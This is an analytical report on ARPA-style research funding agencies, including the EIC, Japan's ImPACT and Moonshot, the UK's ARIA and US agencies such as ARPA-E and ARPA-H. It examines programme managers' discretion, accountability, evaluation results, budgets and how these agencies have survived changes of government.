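The EIC's advisers have wanted programme managers to do more. In the European Commission's *Implementing the Pro-active Management of the EIC Pathfinder*, an expert group recommended that managers actively manage Pathfinder portfolios and help move results into use. In a paper on expanding the EIC, the EIC Board credited managers with strong groups of projects in biotechnology, energy storage and quantum technology. But the Board said the EIC had still not fully defined their role or given them the resources and responsibilities they needed. In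 another statement, the Board proposed a trial in which managers would become "Programme Directors" with greater authority, in line with the ARPA model.

The board advises on the EIC's strategy, so it is not an independent evaluator, and it praised the range of projects more than their results. The European Innovation Council's *EIC Impact Report 2025* (2025) counts more than 100 start-ups that Pathfinder and Transition projects had set up or were setting up. This figure includes companies that did not yet exist, and it does not show how many would have started without a manager's help.

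### The ARPA-style pilot and the next EU budget

In 2026 the EIC began a pilot called Advanced Innovation Challenges, which funds projects in two stages. Teams first get €300,000 to test feasibility for up to nine months, and the most promising can then get up to €2.5 million for up to two and a half years, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *European Innovation Council*, a notice for applicants. The first two topics are AI-powered robots and replacements for animal testing.

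The EIC's Advanced Innovation Challenges pilot received 709 proposals and chose 20 for the first stage, according to the European Innovation Council's *What is the EIC Advanced Innovation Challenges*. If each team receives €300,000, the 20 teams will use up the pilot's 2026 budget of €6 million. Pathfinder has €262 million for the same year, according to the University of Geneva's *European Innovation Council (EIC) Work Programme 2026 is Published*. The second stage of the pilot has produced no results yet, because it will go ahead only if the Commission adopts a 2027 work programme that funds it, as the University of Udine's *HORIZON EUROPE* explains.

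Programme managers shape and steer the EIC's pilot challenges together with future users, according to Systematic Paris-Region's *EIC Advanced Innovation Challenges*. But the EIC mainly wants to learn whether staged grants bring technologies to market faster and whether involving users early increases uptake, according to Science|Business' *The European Innovation Council will pilot ARPA-style challenge calls on physical AI*. Germany's SPRIND already runs staged contests in which juries decide which teams advance. The EIC's pilot could succeed in the same way without showing whether a manager with more personal discretion would do better.

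The lessons are meant to inform a wider use of ARPA methods from 2028. In July 2025 the Commission proposed an EIC with more ARPA-style funding, a role in defence technology and some use of public procurement, according to Horizonte Europa, Spain's portal for EU research funding. The EIC's budget would more than triple to €34.5 billion, Science|Business reported, though this would not by itself give programme managers more authority over the money. The European Parliament and the member states can change the figure before they approve a budget. The board welcomed the plan in October 2025 and asked for stronger programme management.

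### What ImPACT allowed its managers to do

Japan's ImPACT programme (Impulsing Paradigm Change through Disruptive Technologies) ran from fiscal 2014 to fiscal 2018. The government put ¥55 billion (about $520 million at early 2018 exchange rates) into a five-year fund, which let managers change their spending plans without waiting for each year's budget. SPRIND lacked that freedom in its early years.

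Japan had no established profession of programme managers, so the government advertised for managers and programme ideas together, instead of hiring the managers first as DARPA does. It chose 12 managers from 180 applications in 2014 and four from 76 in 2015. The managers spent months refining their plans in private meetings with the council's members and other advisers. Once the council approved a plan, the manager chose the research organisations, divided the budget among them, and could speed up, slow down, stop or redirect their work.

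JST employed the managers and commissioned the research. Unlike DARPA managers, those from universities could spend 10 per cent of their time on research within their own programmes, which meant they could fund their own laboratories. The council warned about this conflict of interest but also found that programmes whose managers did research tended to score higher in the final evaluation. Those managers may have known their fields better, or the scoring may have favoured academic work.

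Seiko Shirasaka's programme shows what a manager could do with these powers. He planned a small radar satellite that could image disaster areas through cloud and darkness. He decided that a company could not survive on disaster work alone, so he changed the target to a group of satellites that would also serve everyday customers. He brought the first test in orbit forward by a year and cut the target cost per satellite by more than three-quarters. The Cabinet Office's follow-up evaluation, *革新的研究開発推進プログラム（ImPACT）の追跡評価報告書* (2025), reports that his company, Synspective, went public in December 2024.

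Hiroyuki Noji, who ran a programme on artificial cells, heard about another scientist's unpublished method for copying long strands of DNA without living cells. He brought the scientist into the programme, arranged for JST to pay for an international patent application about a month before the deadline, and spent almost a year looking for a chief executive for a new company. ImPACT spent about ¥230 million on the scientist's research. The vaccine maker Moderna bought the company, OriCiro Genomics, for $85 million in 2023.

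Individual discretion was only part of Noji's success, though. He told the Cabinet Office that without months of guidance from officials and advisers before the research began, his programme would probably have ended as basic engineering research. Reviewers may therefore improve a manager's plan, at least when they give advice early and then let the manager act on it.

### How much the managers changed

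Fifteen of the 16 managers gave the highest rating to their freedom to change research organisations and funding during a programme. But only six held stage gates, where a manager decides whether each project should continue. The council found that some programmes made few changes to their teams or budgets.

All 16 programmes ran to the end. The final evaluation does not give the number of individual projects that managers stopped, but it does give examples of active management. One manager had several teams compete to develop parts of a machine for sorting cells, and built the final system mainly from the technologies that survived. Another stopped a line of laser research after a different government agency agreed to fund it.

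The council itself moved little money between programmes. It had promised about 80 per cent of the fund at the start. Eleven programmes eventually received more than their original budgets, three received the same and two received less. The larger cut was about 11 per cent.

Frequent reviews may also have discouraged ImPACT's managers from making changes. Advisers held 27 closed review meetings between January 2015 and August 2017. Some managers complained that approvals were slow and that the meetings weakened their independence, while others wanted more advice from specialists. Managers therefore sometimes had less freedom than the programme's rules gave them.

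### The chocolate study

In ImPACT's best-known controversy, Yoshinori Yamakawa, a manager who came from a consulting firm, used his freedom to publicise weak evidence. He ran a programme on measuring brain health, and the government had allocated ¥3.3 billion to his projects, according to The Japan Times (2018).

Yamakawa's team used brain scans to calculate an index of brain health, based partly on the amount of grey matter. To find companies for joint research, he ran a contest in which about 30 volunteers tried each product for a month and had scans before and after. The confectionery company Meiji asked to test dark chocolate in the same way. Thirty people aged 45 to 68 ate it for four weeks, and their grey-matter index rose.

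The study had no comparison group, so the rise could have had other causes, such as differences between scanning sessions. The team had not published a paper either. But in January 2017 Yamakawa and Meiji presented the result to about 160 people, many of them journalists, under a title suggesting a path towards "rejuvenating" the brain. Meiji then advertised the joint research in six newspapers. Press criticism began within a week of the presentation.

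The Cabinet Office's inquiry report, *ＢＨＱチャレンジ等に関する外部専門家ヒアリングのとりまとめ報告書* (2018), explains how this happened. Yamakawa had toned down Meiji's draft, which said the study had confirmed the effect. Officials at the Cabinet Office and JST saw the plans in advance but deferred to him, because ImPACT's principle was to leave management to the programme manager. They also relied on his assurance that brain scientists had checked the work. A month after the presentation, the programme held an award ceremony for other products in the contest, despite the criticism.

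The team later compared the chocolate eaters with a group that had not tried any product, and found a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The outside experts still asked for a new trial with a proper comparison group. They thought the index was a reasonable way to track ageing in the brain, but said the team had not randomised the experiment well enough to announce its results publicly. They held Yamakawa mainly responsible, and said JST and the Cabinet Office should have made their own checks.

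The government's response was fairly narrow, and ImPACT's managers kept their power to choose teams and move money. Yamakawa's contest ended, and his team had to base its announcements on published papers, according to the Cabinet Office's *山川 PMプログラムのＢＨＱ問題について* (2018). JST and the Cabinet Office would ask outside experts to check newsworthy announcements from any ImPACT programme. Independent testing like IARPA's might have caught the problem earlier, because someone other than the manager would have had to approve the experiment's design.

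### What the evaluations found

In 2019, a panel of four or five outside experts assessed each ImPACT programme. Of the 74 experts, 66 gave the top mark for new ideas or technical surprises, but only 35 did so for how clearly the programme had identified the obstacles to putting its results into use. Three programmes did well on almost every question. They worked on tough, light plastics; Shirasaka's satellites; and a system for collecting medical data over wireless networks and analysing it.

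Two of those three came from the second round of four programmes, which started later and with ¥1.5 billion each, about half as much as the first 12. A lack of time or money is therefore a less likely reason for the other programmes' weaker marks, although four programmes are too few for a firm conclusion.

The Cabinet Office's follow-up in 2025 also picked out three programmes that showed signs of changing society or industry. Only Shirasaka's was on both lists. Noji's was an addition, which is reasonable because the sale to Moderna came after the first evaluation. The third was Yamakawa's, which the Cabinet Office credited with starting to change public attitudes to brain health. Some local governments and companies use his index, but the report includes no measurement of public attitudes. Yamakawa also said that companies had gradually left his consortium and that start-ups were struggling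 to expand their work with the index. The Cabinet Office had run ImPACT, so it was partly judging its own work, with advice from a four-person outside committee.

The follow-up also highlights 15 start-ups that came out of ImPACT, compared with five from FIRST, an earlier Japanese programme with twice the budget. The comparison with SIP, a programme that began at about the same time as ImPACT, is less clear because the report lists two SIP start-ups in its text and nine in its table.

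The report's total of ¥90.3 billion raised by companies linked to ImPACT is misleading. Almost half of it was raised by Spiber, a materials company that started in 2007, seven years before ImPACT. Another ¥12.75 billion is listed for OriCiro. At ¥150 to the dollar, that is exactly the $85 million Moderna paid for the company, so it seems to be the purchase price rather than money invested in OriCiro.

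About 17 per cent of ImPACT's scientific papers were among the most cited tenth in their fields, compared with 14 per cent for CREST, a large JST programme for basic research, and 10 per cent for Japan's ordinary research grants. The share was 18 per cent for JST's ERATO and 20 per cent for FIRST. These figures are not adjusted for the size of the grants or the researchers' previous records.

A survey of participants gives the most direct evidence of whether ImPACT changed what research was done, though the respondents had benefited from the programme. Thirty-six per cent said that without ImPACT they would not have done similar research, 52 per cent would have done it differently, and 12 per cent would have done much the same. The money seems to have mattered a great deal, since three-quarters of those who would not have done the research said that no other fund was large enough.

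### Moonshot's extra layer

The council thought ImPACT's five themes, such as making everyday life healthy and comfortable, were too broad for people to picture success, so it wanted the programme's successor to have more specific goals. It also recommended closer supervision by a full-time programme director, who would guide the managers every day. The successor, Moonshot, therefore has long-range goals set by the government, most of them for 2050. Each goal has a director, and managers run projects under that director.

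This takes away much of a manager's freedom to choose the problem, but the director does not necessarily weaken the manager in other ways. DARPA managers also answer to an office director. The council recommended that outside experts evaluate projects only at the end of each stage and on completion, leaving the manager largely free in between. One well-informed director could interfere less than ImPACT's frequent review meetings did.

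Other recommendations would make it easier to stop or expand projects. The council wanted several projects to start small and compete, with the best receiving more money. It proposed replacing managers where appropriate, linking their pay to evaluations, and letting important programmes run for more than five years. It also wanted the government to say in advance which kinds of failure were acceptable, because ImPACT had largely left this to each evaluator.

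Moonshot changed the goals, supervision and timescale at once, so even if its results are better than ImPACT's, it will be difficult to tell which change was responsible. Adachi (2021), in *日本の科学技術イノベーションに関する政策過程の検討*, uses ImPACT to examine a wider criticism of Japanese science policy, that the government may not carry lessons from one large research programme into the next.

### Did limited discretion hold back the results?

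Limits on managers' powers may have hurt ImPACT's results, since reviews slowed some decisions and early spending commitments left little money to move to the best programmes. But the council's evaluation also gives reasons that have little to do with those powers. ImPACT had no military buyer to take up its inventions. Managers had to take large risks and also show within five years how their work would change society, although a risky project may fail or need longer. According to the evaluation, its scores may also be unreliable, because some of the outside experts did not seem to understand ImPACT's purpose.

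The EIC offers no better test, because its managers have never fully controlled a portfolio that could be compared with one chosen by evaluators alone. The board's proposed trial of programme directors could allow this comparison if the EIC gave the new powers to only some of its managers. Researchers could still compare the six ImPACT programmes that used stage gates with the ten that did not. The council called for a study of which management methods were associated with the best results.

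## How does the UK's ARIA empower its programme directors and answer for them?

ARIA's programme directors have more power than managers at the European Innovation Council or Japan's Moonshot. They choose a problem, design a programme around it and pick the research teams, subject mainly to the chief executive's approval. Ministers decide how much money ARIA gets but not which research it funds. Auditors have found the agency's finances in order, but they do not assess the quality of the research. Members of both Houses of Parliament have questioned where the money goes and how ARIA deals with conflicts of interest.

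### The freedoms in the ARIA Act

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) lets ARIA give extra weight to research that could bring large benefits but "carries a high risk of failure". Public bodies must normally show value for money, and a failed project can look like waste. Matt Clifford, ARIA's founding chair, said in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the clause helps ARIA in its dealings with the National Audit Office, which audits public spending. The clause does not excuse carelessness, and ARIA's policy tolerates very little risk of fraud, lawbreaking or harm to people.

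Ministers fund ARIA through grants, appoint its chair and other non-executive board members, and can give it directions on national security, but they do not approve its programmes. The government chose the first chief executive, but the chair now proposes each new one, and ministers can refuse only on national security grounds. The government approved a single business case for the whole agency. Kit Malthouse, an MP on the Commons committee, asked repeatedly whether officials questioned ARIA's plans each time it drew down money. Clifford and Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, said finance staff on both sides discussed the payments but ARIA did not have to make its case again.

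ARIA's programme on ways to cool the climate provoked a public backlash, which was an early test of the agency's independence. Clifford said the science secretary had strongly defended that independence.

The Act also exempts ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from a public body. The government argued that such requests were not the right way to scrutinise an agency with so few staff. A member of the Lords replied that the exemption would make people suspicious of the agency (Research Professional News, *Peer says exempting Aria from FOI rules engenders mistrust*, 2021). MPs had generally welcomed the plan for ARIA but raised similar concerns, according to a House of Lords briefing on the bill.

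Gur told the Commons committee that the exemption was not a licence for secrecy. For the climate-cooling programme, ARIA published its contracts and the research proposals behind them. In Lords questions transcribed in Westminster Brief's *ARIA* (2025), a minister defended the agency's record by pointing to its annual reports and quarterly disclosures. ARIA must still answer requests for environmental information. Its *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request* (2025) records that someone asked in October 2025 how it was meeting its legal duty on biodiversity, and that it replied four weeks later by sending its annual report.

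The government's argument about staff numbers weakens as ARIA grows. The agency's openness is largely voluntary. For instance, its latest annual report omits the number of projects that directors have stopped, and outsiders have no legal right to find out.

The last main exemption frees ARIA from much of public procurement law, so it can buy research services and equipment without the formal competitions that other public bodies must usually hold. The main argument for this is speed, because ARIA can go straight to the specialist a director wants, whereas procurement law limited SPRIND's early contracts with inventors. The argument against it is that competitions help prevent high prices and favouritism, and in a small field a director may know many of the possible suppliers.

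ARIA still holds competitions for some large contracts. It planned to buy £35,000 of transcription software directly but to invite bids for an £8.3 million contract in a neurotechnology programme (ARIA, 2026).

### From a new director to a running programme

ARIA recruits its directors in groups through open calls, roughly every two years, and they serve for three to five years. A second group arrived in April 2025, and the agency had 16 directors that September. According to ARIA's recruitment page, applications closed on 28 September 2026 for a third group, which is due to start in May 2027.

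About three-quarters of the first group of directors had mainly academic backgrounds, so ARIA looked for more people from companies and start-ups for the second group. It also told the new directors to explore at least one idea besides the one they arrived with. Exploring other ideas can change a director's plans considerably. Jenny Read, a vision scientist in the first group, joined to apply her field to robotics but concluded that robots' bodies were the more neglected problem.

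A director first defines an "opportunity space", ARIA's term for an important but neglected area of research that could support several programmes. ARIA also awards small "seed" grants in the area for researchers to try bold ideas alongside the main programme.

After consulting researchers, the director publishes a "thesis", which sets out the case for a programme, and invites comments. The director of the climate-cooling programme added rules at this stage on which experiments ARIA would not fund. The director then asks the chief executive to approve the programme and its budget. Clifford said ARIA should launch a programme only if its success alone would justify the agency's existence. This test favours ambition, but it also rewards directors who overstate the possible benefits.

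ARIA then invites proposals, and outside experts review them. The director looks for the ones that best fit the thesis and can reject a reviewer's favourite. Gur recalled cases in which a reviewer could not understand why ARIA would turn down the leading name in a field, but the director preferred a junior researcher's idea.

Once the work starts, the director reviews each project every quarter and rates it red, amber or green. ARIA pays teams in arrears for costs it has checked, and its contracts let it stop future payments with 60 days' notice, according to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026). Suraj Bramhavar, the first director to launch a programme, decided within six months that two of his projects were not what he had expected, and ARIA moved to close them.

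There is more public evidence of ARIA expanding and redirecting work than of it making cuts. The annual report describes a £50 million laboratory for testing new AI hardware, which grew out of Bramhavar's programme, and a change of direction in parts of Safeguarded AI. ARIA also added overly passive portfolio management to its top strategic risks, and it now reviews every programme annually to reduce that risk.

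Programmes can continue under a different director. In September 2025 Gur told MPs about Nathan Wolfe's plan to engineer the way cells produce energy, but by July 2026 Ryan Olf was leading the programme in that area.

MPs were less convinced by the length of the programmes. Allison Gardner, a member of the Commons committee, said a team doing something radical might need three years just to get its equipment working. Gur replied that a successful programme could lead to a second or third. Clifford added that if nobody else wanted to fund the work after three to five years, ARIA would have failed. Gardner said this did not reassure her that ARIA differed from other short-term funders. Her criticism applies to most agencies that follow the ARPA model, since they rely on fixed terms to force decisions.

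### Who can stop a director?

| Who | Power over a programme | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Programme director | Designs it, chooses teams, and redirects or stops projects | Needs the chief executive's approval for the programme and for major awards |
| Chief executive | Approves or rejects programmes and major awards | Must account to the board and Parliament for the spending |
| Board | Agrees the agency's strategy and its appetite for risk | Does not decide on individual programmes or projects |
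| Ethics and Social Responsibility Committee | Reviews programmes and makes recommendations | Cannot stop a project |
| Ministers | Provide the money and can intervene on national security grounds | Do not approve programmes |

Gardner suggested that an ethics panel should have the power to stop a project. Gur disagreed, saying that such a committee would have to be cautious and would settle on whatever all its members could accept. For its climate cooling programme, ARIA compromised by setting up a separate committee of international experts. They read every proposal ARIA was considering funding and advised Gur on it. They could also criticise the programme publicly at any time without permission. They could not overrule ARIA, but the risk of public embarrassment may be a real deterrent.

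The chief executive is therefore the most important check on a director. Gur said this worked because he and the 16 directors could sit around one table and explain every funding decision. That will become harder as ARIA's budget grows and it recruits more directors. ARIA seems to recognise this problem, as it lists programme selection as a new strategic risk. It has tightened its minimum standards for approval and hired a senior technologist to help assess proposed programmes.

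### Budget and running costs

By March 2026 ARIA had approved 15 programmes, eight of them in the previous 12 months, and was funding more than 200 research teams. Its spending rose fivefold in a year as the first programmes got under way:

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | £30.7m | £152.3m |
| Research and development | £16.5m | £128.5m |
| Staff costs | £6.4m | £10.4m |
| Other operating costs | £7.7m | £13.3m |
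| New awards | £295m | £221m |
| Active funding agreements at year end | £295m | £514m |
| Full-time equivalent staff at year end | 50.3 | 81.5 |

Running costs fell from 46 per cent of spending to about 16 per cent, mostly because ARIA had to hire people before it could fund much research. The figure for research and development includes workshops and £17.7 million for organisations that help researchers start companies or build prototypes. ARIA spent £109.3 million on its opportunity spaces, or 72 per cent of the total.

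ARIA spent £31.7 million less than Parliament had authorised. It says it does not try to use up its limit, because directors need to be able to expand or stop work as evidence comes in. The underspend is consistent with active management, but it could also come from projects starting late, and the accounts do not separate the two.

There is little evidence on how quickly ARIA works. Kathleen Fisher, who created the HACMS programme at DARPA and became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, describes a team that went from an idea to a working battery for Arctic equipment in three months. She says this could have taken up to four years with traditional funding. The example is encouraging, but the comparison is an estimate for a single device. ARIA reports that it responded to 96 per cent of teams' quarterly reports within 30 working days, but its annual report does not include the usual time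 between an application and an award.

### Activation partners and their American ties

ARIA has no single customer waiting for its results, so it pays outside organisations, which it calls activation partners, to help move them into use. It had nine at first and opened a second call in April 2026. They include investors, engineers and groups that train scientists to start companies:

- *Amodo Design* builds equipment and prototypes for more than 55 ARIA-funded teams.
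- *Fifty Years*, an investment firm, has supported 86 scientists and engineers, who have started 26 companies and raised more than £7.5 million.
- *Pillar VC*, another investor, places AI researchers in British laboratories.
- *Google DeepMind* provides AI tools and workshops without payment from ARIA.

As with the start-up counts from other agencies, these figures do not show additionality.

In its benchmark for the Dutch government, Renaissance Philanthropy, another partner, lists ARIA's autonomy and flexible contracting among the agency's strengths. It also warns that ARIA's work could become fragmented and that its ways of getting results into use are still developing. Renaissance Philanthropy's financial tie to ARIA calls for some caution about the praise and makes the criticisms more credible.

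Most of the partners are based in the United States, and this dominated part of a House of Lords hearing on 8 September 2026. *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the former science minister Paul Drayson feared the partners would become "acquisition partners", helping foreign investors to buy the best of ARIA's inventions. He said Britain's main weakness was in commercialising its research rather than attracting investment, and asked whether ARIA should prefer British partners.

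Fisher replied that the Americans were first-rate investors who knew how to turn science into companies, and that ARIA required them to set up in the UK and spend all of ARIA's money there. She thought a young company's survival mattered more than where its investment came from. She added that keeping companies in Britain was not only ARIA's responsibility.

ARIA's conditions are stricter than Drayson's criticism might suggest. The agency does not put money into its partners' investment funds or pay for foreign partners to set up in Britain. But the conditions only control where the partners spend ARIA's money. They do not stop a successful company from moving abroad or being sold to a foreign buyer, which was Drayson's main concern. Choosing partners by nationality would not fully solve the problem, because a British investor might also sell to a foreign buyer.

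### Where the awards go

London, the East of England and the South East received 67.6 per cent of the value of ARIA's awards in 2025–26, or 79 per cent of the money that stayed in the UK. The North East received 0.7 per cent and the West Midlands 1 per cent. ARIA's breakdown lists nothing for Wales, Northern Ireland or the East Midlands. A single large award can distort one year's figures, but MPs were already worried about the same pattern in 2025.

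Gur told them that directors judge a proposal by how well it fits the programme, not by the institution's reputation. He said that in one round of seed grants for plant research, none of the winners came from the South East. He accepted that institutions in the region had probably been quicker to apply, and said two new directors were touring the country to meet researchers. Only three of the eight new programmes met ARIA's target for geographical diversity while directors were developing them. Fisher told the Lords a year later that "we are not where we want to be".

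ARIA has also faced questions about funding teams abroad. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2026), a minister said more than 80 per cent of funding was going to UK-based teams. ARIA's figure for 2025–26 was 85.4 per cent. Gur said foreign applicants must show how their work would benefit the UK, and that seven organisations had set up British subsidiaries.

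### Audits and conflicts of interest

The head of the National Audit Office gave ARIA's 2025–26 accounts a clean opinion, finding that they were accurate and that ARIA had spent its money on the purposes Parliament intended. Internal auditors from the firm Forvis Mazars gave their top rating to three of the four areas they examined, including programme monitoring. They gave their second-highest rating to the fourth, ARIA's work on attracting a diverse range of job applicants. Neither he nor the internal auditors judged whether programme directors had chosen worthwhile research.

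The most serious dispute about conflicts of interest involved Clifford. Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he planned to join the AI company Anthropic, the science minister told the Commons committee in a letter (McDonald, 2026). They decided that he could remain ARIA's chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. The news became public on 2 September. Two days later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called it a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

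Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, as Jones reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). McDonald agreed that Clifford could remain until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were working. Fisher told the Lords on 8 September that ARIA had played no part in the decision to let Clifford stay.

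ARIA's chair does not choose research projects, which limited the possible harm. But the chair sets the chief executive's objectives and leads the board that agrees the agency's strategy, and much of ARIA's work involves AI. Clifford could not easily have done the job properly while staying out of all these decisions.

A similar problem could arise with programme directors, who have more direct control over money. Malthouse asked Gur in 2025 what would stop a director from leaving to join a company they had funded. Directors could not fund projects in which they had a financial interest, but Gur said ARIA was still writing its rules on departures. He planned to take them to the board about four weeks later, and did not expect any director to leave before early 2027. The 2025–26 annual report explains how board members declare their interests but does not mention rules for departing programme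 directors.

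## Why do some of these agencies survive changes of government?

Agencies on the ARPA model have survived changes of government when those who controlled their budgets wanted to keep them. In the United States, Congress refused to close ARPA-E and held ARPA-H's budget steady for 2026, despite requests from the White House. In the United Kingdom and Germany, new governments chose to keep agencies that earlier ones had founded. Legal protection has mattered less. Several American copies were backed by an Act of Congress but still stalled because they lacked money or their own department's support. A government can also keep an agency's name while changing who decides what it works on.

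### Nine cases compared

The last four cases in the table ended, stalled or never opened. Without them, it would be impossible to tell whether the survivors' shared features helped them survive.

| Agency | Founding sponsor | Legal position | Main threat | Money | Who defended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | Congress, under George W. Bush | Act of 2007 | White House proposed closure four times, then a deep cut | About $350m in fiscal 2026 | Senators of both parties, investors, companies, universities |
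| ARPA-H | President Biden | Acts of 2022 | White House proposed a 37% cut for 2026 and again for 2027 | $1.5bn in fiscal 2026 | Congress, medical research groups |
| IARPA | Intelligence director's office, under Bush | Part of a larger office | Staff cuts at that office, and talk of closing it | Not public | The office's new leaders, who gave it new work |
| ARIA | Boris Johnson's Conservatives | Ministers cannot dissolve it before February 2032 | No proposal to close it | £220m a year, rising to £400m by 2029/30 | Labour ministers |
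| SPRIND | Angela Merkel's coalition | Company in federal ownership | No proposal to close it | €216.5m in 2024 | Three successive coalitions |
| HSARPA | Congress, under Bush | Act of 2002 | Weak support inside its department | Depended on its department | Former DARPA staff, many of whom left |
| ARPA-I | Congress, under Biden | Act of 2021 | Almost no funding | $3.2m in fiscal 2023 | No established group of funded researchers |
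| Canada's planned agency | Justin Trudeau's Liberals | Election promise only | The same party chose a different design | C$2bn promised | No staff or funded researchers to defend it |
| ImPACT | Shinzo Abe's government | Five-year fund | Planned end in fiscal 2018 | ¥55bn in total | Officials who carried parts of it into Moonshot |

### ARPA-E's long budget fight

The first Trump administration proposed closing ARPA-E in all four of its annual budgets, for fiscal 2018 to 2021. Congress instead raised the agency's funding from $306 million in 2017 to $427 million in 2021. Republicans controlled both houses when Congress rejected the first two proposals, so the agency's survival did not depend on the president's opponents. Lamar Alexander, the Republican senator who chaired the Senate subcommittee that wrote ARPA-E's budget during these years, was one of its strongest supporters. He had helped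 to request the National Academies report that proposed the agency.

In 2017 the energy department also withheld $91 million that Congress had already provided for ARPA-E, because the president's budget proposed ending the agency. The Government Accountability Office found that this was unlawful, and the department released the money.

The second Trump administration sought to cut the agency's budget instead of closing it, requesting $200 million for fiscal 2026, down from $460 million the year before. The House of Representatives' bill provided $350 million, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' summary, *House Appropriators Markup FY26 Spending Packages*. *APPROPRIATIONS UPDATE*, a newsletter on research spending, puts a later proposal of $300 million at 14 per cent below the 2026 level, which implies that the final figure was also roughly $350 million.

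This defence was weaker than Congress's earlier ones. The House kept total spending on energy and water agencies within 1 per cent of the 2025 level (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but cut ARPA-E by almost a quarter. The energy department's much larger office for efficiency and renewable energy (EERE) fared worse and would have lost nearly half its budget.

The $300 million proposal is for fiscal 2027. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) sent it to the full House in May 2026, in a bill that gives the department's Office of Science $1.39 billion more than the White House wanted, according to the House Science Committee. The Appropriations Committee was therefore willing to defend basic energy research against the president while cutting ARPA-E further. The bill left the committee without bipartisan support, and disagreement had also slowed the Senate's work, according to Third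 Way, a centre-left think tank. The final budget could therefore be quite different.

The administration does not seem to be planning to close ARPA-E immediately. The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request includes another of the open calls that ARPA-E holds every three years. Smaller budgets will mainly affect new programmes, because ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of each project at the start. A new director could have little money to pursue a good idea.

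### ARPA-H kept its budget but lost its director

The Trump administration dismissed Renee Wegrzyn, ARPA-H's first director, in February 2025, just over two years after she took the post. Later that year it replaced her with Alicia Jackson, another former DARPA official, while the agency was facing budget cuts, as BioSpace reported. Jackson's background brought some continuity in methods, but the dismissal showed that ARPA-H's founding laws did not prevent a new government from replacing the person who approves its programmes.

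For fiscal 2026 the White House proposed cutting ARPA-H from $1.5 billion to $945 million and moving it out of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Congress kept the budget at $1.5 billion, and President Trump signed the spending package on 3 February 2026. The White House asked for $945 million again for 2027, according to the Clinical Research Forum, which represents clinical researchers. That would be a 37 per cent cut, compared with about 10 per cent for NIH.

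Medical research groups have defended ARPA-H. Dehoney (2026), of the advocacy group Research!America, asked Congress to raise the agency's 2027 budget to $1.7 billion. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI) also wants more money for ARPA-H, but says this money must stay separate from NIH's budget and must not come at the expense of NIH's basic research. Many of ARPA-H's supporters depend much more on NIH, so they might defend ARPA-H less strongly if Congress made them choose between the two.

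*ARPA-H Holds $1.5 Billion Budget, Bets Big on AI and Longevity* (Griffin, 2026) reports that, although its budget was stable, ARPA-H laid off at least 15 people in early February 2026 and ended several programmes, including work on hospital cybersecurity and AI for medical imaging. The source is a company blog, so the report needs confirmation. If programme managers stopped weak work, the ARPA model was operating as intended, but if political appointees ended programmes to make room for new priorities, the managers had lost some of their independence.

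### IARPA after the intelligence cuts

IARPA belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which had between 1,850 and 2,000 staff when Tulsi Gabbard became director in February 2025. By August she had cut more than 500 of them, according to The Fiscal Times' *Gabbard Announces Large Cuts to Intelligence Office Staff and Budget* (2025). She and President Trump had reportedly discussed closing the whole office. Her reorganisation plan, set out in ODNI's *FACT SHEET*, aimed to remove duplicated work and support the president's intelligence priorities.

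IARPA survived with a changed role. In April 2026 it launched five AI programmes through a new "Emerging Technology Accelerator", which IARPA (2026) presented as part of Gabbard's plan to deliver technology to intelligence agencies faster. According to ExecutiveGov, its director, Russell Miller, wants IARPA to be the place where companies learn what technology those agencies need, with a focus on commercial innovation.

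The change could help IARPA avoid a repeat of ACE, whose forecasting methods agencies barely used. But companies already have reasons to develop products that are nearly ready to sell. If the accelerator replaces long-term research instead of adding to it, IARPA may become more useful to its customers while doing less of the work that nobody else would fund. Its budget is secret, so outsiders can't see how the money has shifted.

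### ARIA under Labour

ARIA began as a project of Boris Johnson's Conservative government, and its most prominent champion was his adviser Dominic Cummings. Cummings had left the government by the time it published its plan, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), which linked the agency to Johnson's aim of making Britain a "science superpower". When Labour took office in July 2024, it could easily have treated ARIA as a rival party's experiment.

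The Labour government gave ARIA more money. The June 2025 spending review promised at least £1 billion over four years, up from an initial £800 million over five, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). That raised the planned average from £160 million a year to at least £250 million, before inflation. In September 2025 Labour also reappointed Matt Clifford, who had chaired ARIA under the Conservatives, as ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) records. He resigned a year later because of his new job at Anthropic, not a dispute with ministers.

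ARIA has unusually strong protection from closure. Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, ministers cannot make regulations to dissolve it until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed. After that, they must consult ARIA and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The next general election is due by August 2029, so the government that wins it may be the first able to use this power.

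The ten-year rule has two large gaps. Parliament can pass a new Act at any time to abolish ARIA sooner. The current Act also says that ministers "may" give ARIA grants, with conditions, but doesn't require any particular sum. A hostile government could therefore leave ARIA in existence with too little money to start programmes. No government has yet tried either, so it is unclear how much the rule would help.

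In July 2026 Andy Burnham's Labour government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had sponsored ARIA since 2023. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigns research and its links with industry to a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). ARIA now belongs to BIST. The AI Security Institute, which signed a collaboration agreement with ARIA in 2025, moved to the Cabinet Office. Two of the main public bodies funding AI safety research in Britain therefore now answer to different departments.

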